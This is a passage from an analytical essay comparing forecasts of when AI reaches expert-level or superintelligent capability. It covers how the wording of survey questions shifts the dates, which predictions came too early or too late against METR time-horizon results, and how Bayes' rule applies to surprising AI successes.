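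That condition makes the headline date too early. If the overall chance is 80%, a 50% conditional chance by 2050 is only a 40% chance. The panel's conditional chance rose to 75% before 2065, so the unconditional chance reaches 50% around 2057.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human ones without AI | Probably 2027 |
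| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Ord, 2026 | Able to take over the world, and doubling the pace of science and technology | 2038 |
| Panel's superforecasters, spring 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 2047, if before 2100 |
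| Panel's experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The forecasts in the first and last rows are more than twenty years apart, but they are for very different events. AI could run a research laboratory without being able to replace a good lawyer, therapist and head teacher at an acceptable price. Greenblatt expects a gap between the two, but only of months or a few years.

Wording alone can also move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the second milestone also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but the survey told people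 to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. Since jobs consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Most of the 69-year gap must therefore come from how people react to the two questions. Sarma and colleagues note that asking about the same milestone in different ways can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

Differing definitions don't fully explain why forecasts differ. Ord's milestone is arguably no harder to reach than Kokotajlo's, yet his median was eight years later. The panel also forecast when AI would reach an exactly defined milestone, an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks. METR's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours by autumn 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Either the experts expected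 progress to slow sharply or they hadn't worked out what the trend implied.

The panel also answered the survey before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs and METR's study of Anthropic, so timing may explain part of the difference between its forecasts and the November ones.

### Forecasts that came too late

The institute's panel has repeatedly underestimated what AI would soon do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems within about a year. If the experts had spread their 60% evenly over 15 years, they would have given the first year a 4% chance.

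In spring 2026, the panel's experts predicted that the best 80% horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, and its superforecasters predicted 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The Olympiad gold medal surprised specialists as well as superforecasters. The specialists had given it an 8.6% chance (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

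People who follow AI closely have made the same mistake. In January 2026, when the best 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November METR measured 27 hours, which is close to her original guess. The comparison isn't exact because METR's new tasks are harder than the old ones, but her first forecast may have been better than she thought.

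### Forecasts that came too early

Forecasters have also expected too much of AI. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than usual but without any very large jumps.

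Readers of *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum thread, compared GPT-5 with the projections in *AI 2027*. The scenario's faster curve projected an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The best score on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, was about 75%, while the scenario had projected 85% by the end of August. One reader called the short horizon strong evidence against the faster curve. The following May, Mythos Preview's horizon was three hours, still below the four hours the curve had projected for five months earlier.

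Lifland and colleagues now estimate that AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario overestimated time horizons but underestimated how much AI with shorter horizons could help research, so neither measure alone shows how accurate it was.

Predictions about AI's wider effects have more often been premature. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. Narayanan pointed out that programmers still have jobs too, though many people expected AI to make them obsolete. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. That could still happen by the end of 2027, but in November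 2026 no model that Epoch AI tested met its standard for employees on any task.

For AI to have an effect beyond benchmarks, several things must happen by the same date. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI will be able to do a job, a 70% chance that it will then be reliable enough, and a 70% chance that employers will then use it. The chance of all three is about 34%. A benchmark result requires only the first, and companies can train their models for the benchmark.

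OpenAI's own forecast is harder to score. In autumn 2025, the company gave itself until September 2026 to build an automated research intern, and it now says it has one. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. That result doesn't contradict the company's claim, because its definition doesn't include a minimum success rate.

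We can't tell from these results who is best at forecasting superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration. A forecaster's record on benchmarks helps us judge their forecast for the next benchmark, but it is much less useful for judging their forecast of an event that has never happened.

### What a surprising success should change

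Suppose a forecaster is weighing two hypotheses. On the fast one, superintelligence arrives by 2030, and on the slow one, it doesn't. She gives the fast hypothesis a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Then agents solve a famous mathematical problem. Bayes' rule tells her how far to move:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the success if fast ÷ chance of the success if slow)*

If the success had a 90% chance under the fast hypothesis and a 30% chance under the slow one, her odds on the fast hypothesis triple to 3:4, and her probability for it rises from 20% to 43%. If the success had an 80% chance under the slow hypothesis instead, her odds rise by only an eighth and her probability rises to 22%, because the success was likely under both hypotheses.

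The formula doesn't include how surprised she is. If the success had a 1% chance under both hypotheses, she should be very surprised but leave her odds at 1 to 4. She should also suspect that both were wrong about mathematics and look for a better hypothesis. Ruthenis's later view is one slow hypothesis under which spectacular proofs are possible.

A run of successes can mislead her in the same way. If each of ten proofs independently raised her odds by an eighth, her probability would rise from 20% to 45%. But if all ten have one cause, such as models becoming very good at mathematics that a computer can check, then after the first proof or two the rest are expected under both hypotheses and should hardly change her estimate.

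Davidson reasoned similarly about METR's study of Anthropic. He divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models do more research work, that work increases total research effort, and that effort produces better models. The study greatly changed his view of the first stage, because models were already contributing far more than he had expected.

The study changed Davidson's mind less on the second question, whether a shortage of chips would hold back progress. Some economists argue that extra research labour achieves very little without extra chips. If they were right, progress should not have doubled, because the supply of chips was growing no faster than before, so the study is strong evidence against their view. But Davidson had always found it more plausible that a chip shortage would start to matter later. The study provides little evidence against that view, because the first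 doubling would have gone smoothly even if it were true.

He changed his view of the third stage only a little, but he warns that sceptics of the first stage, who doubt that AI caused the acceleration, have to become more optimistic about the third. If progress has sped up and AI isn't responsible, research must be producing better models more easily than people thought.
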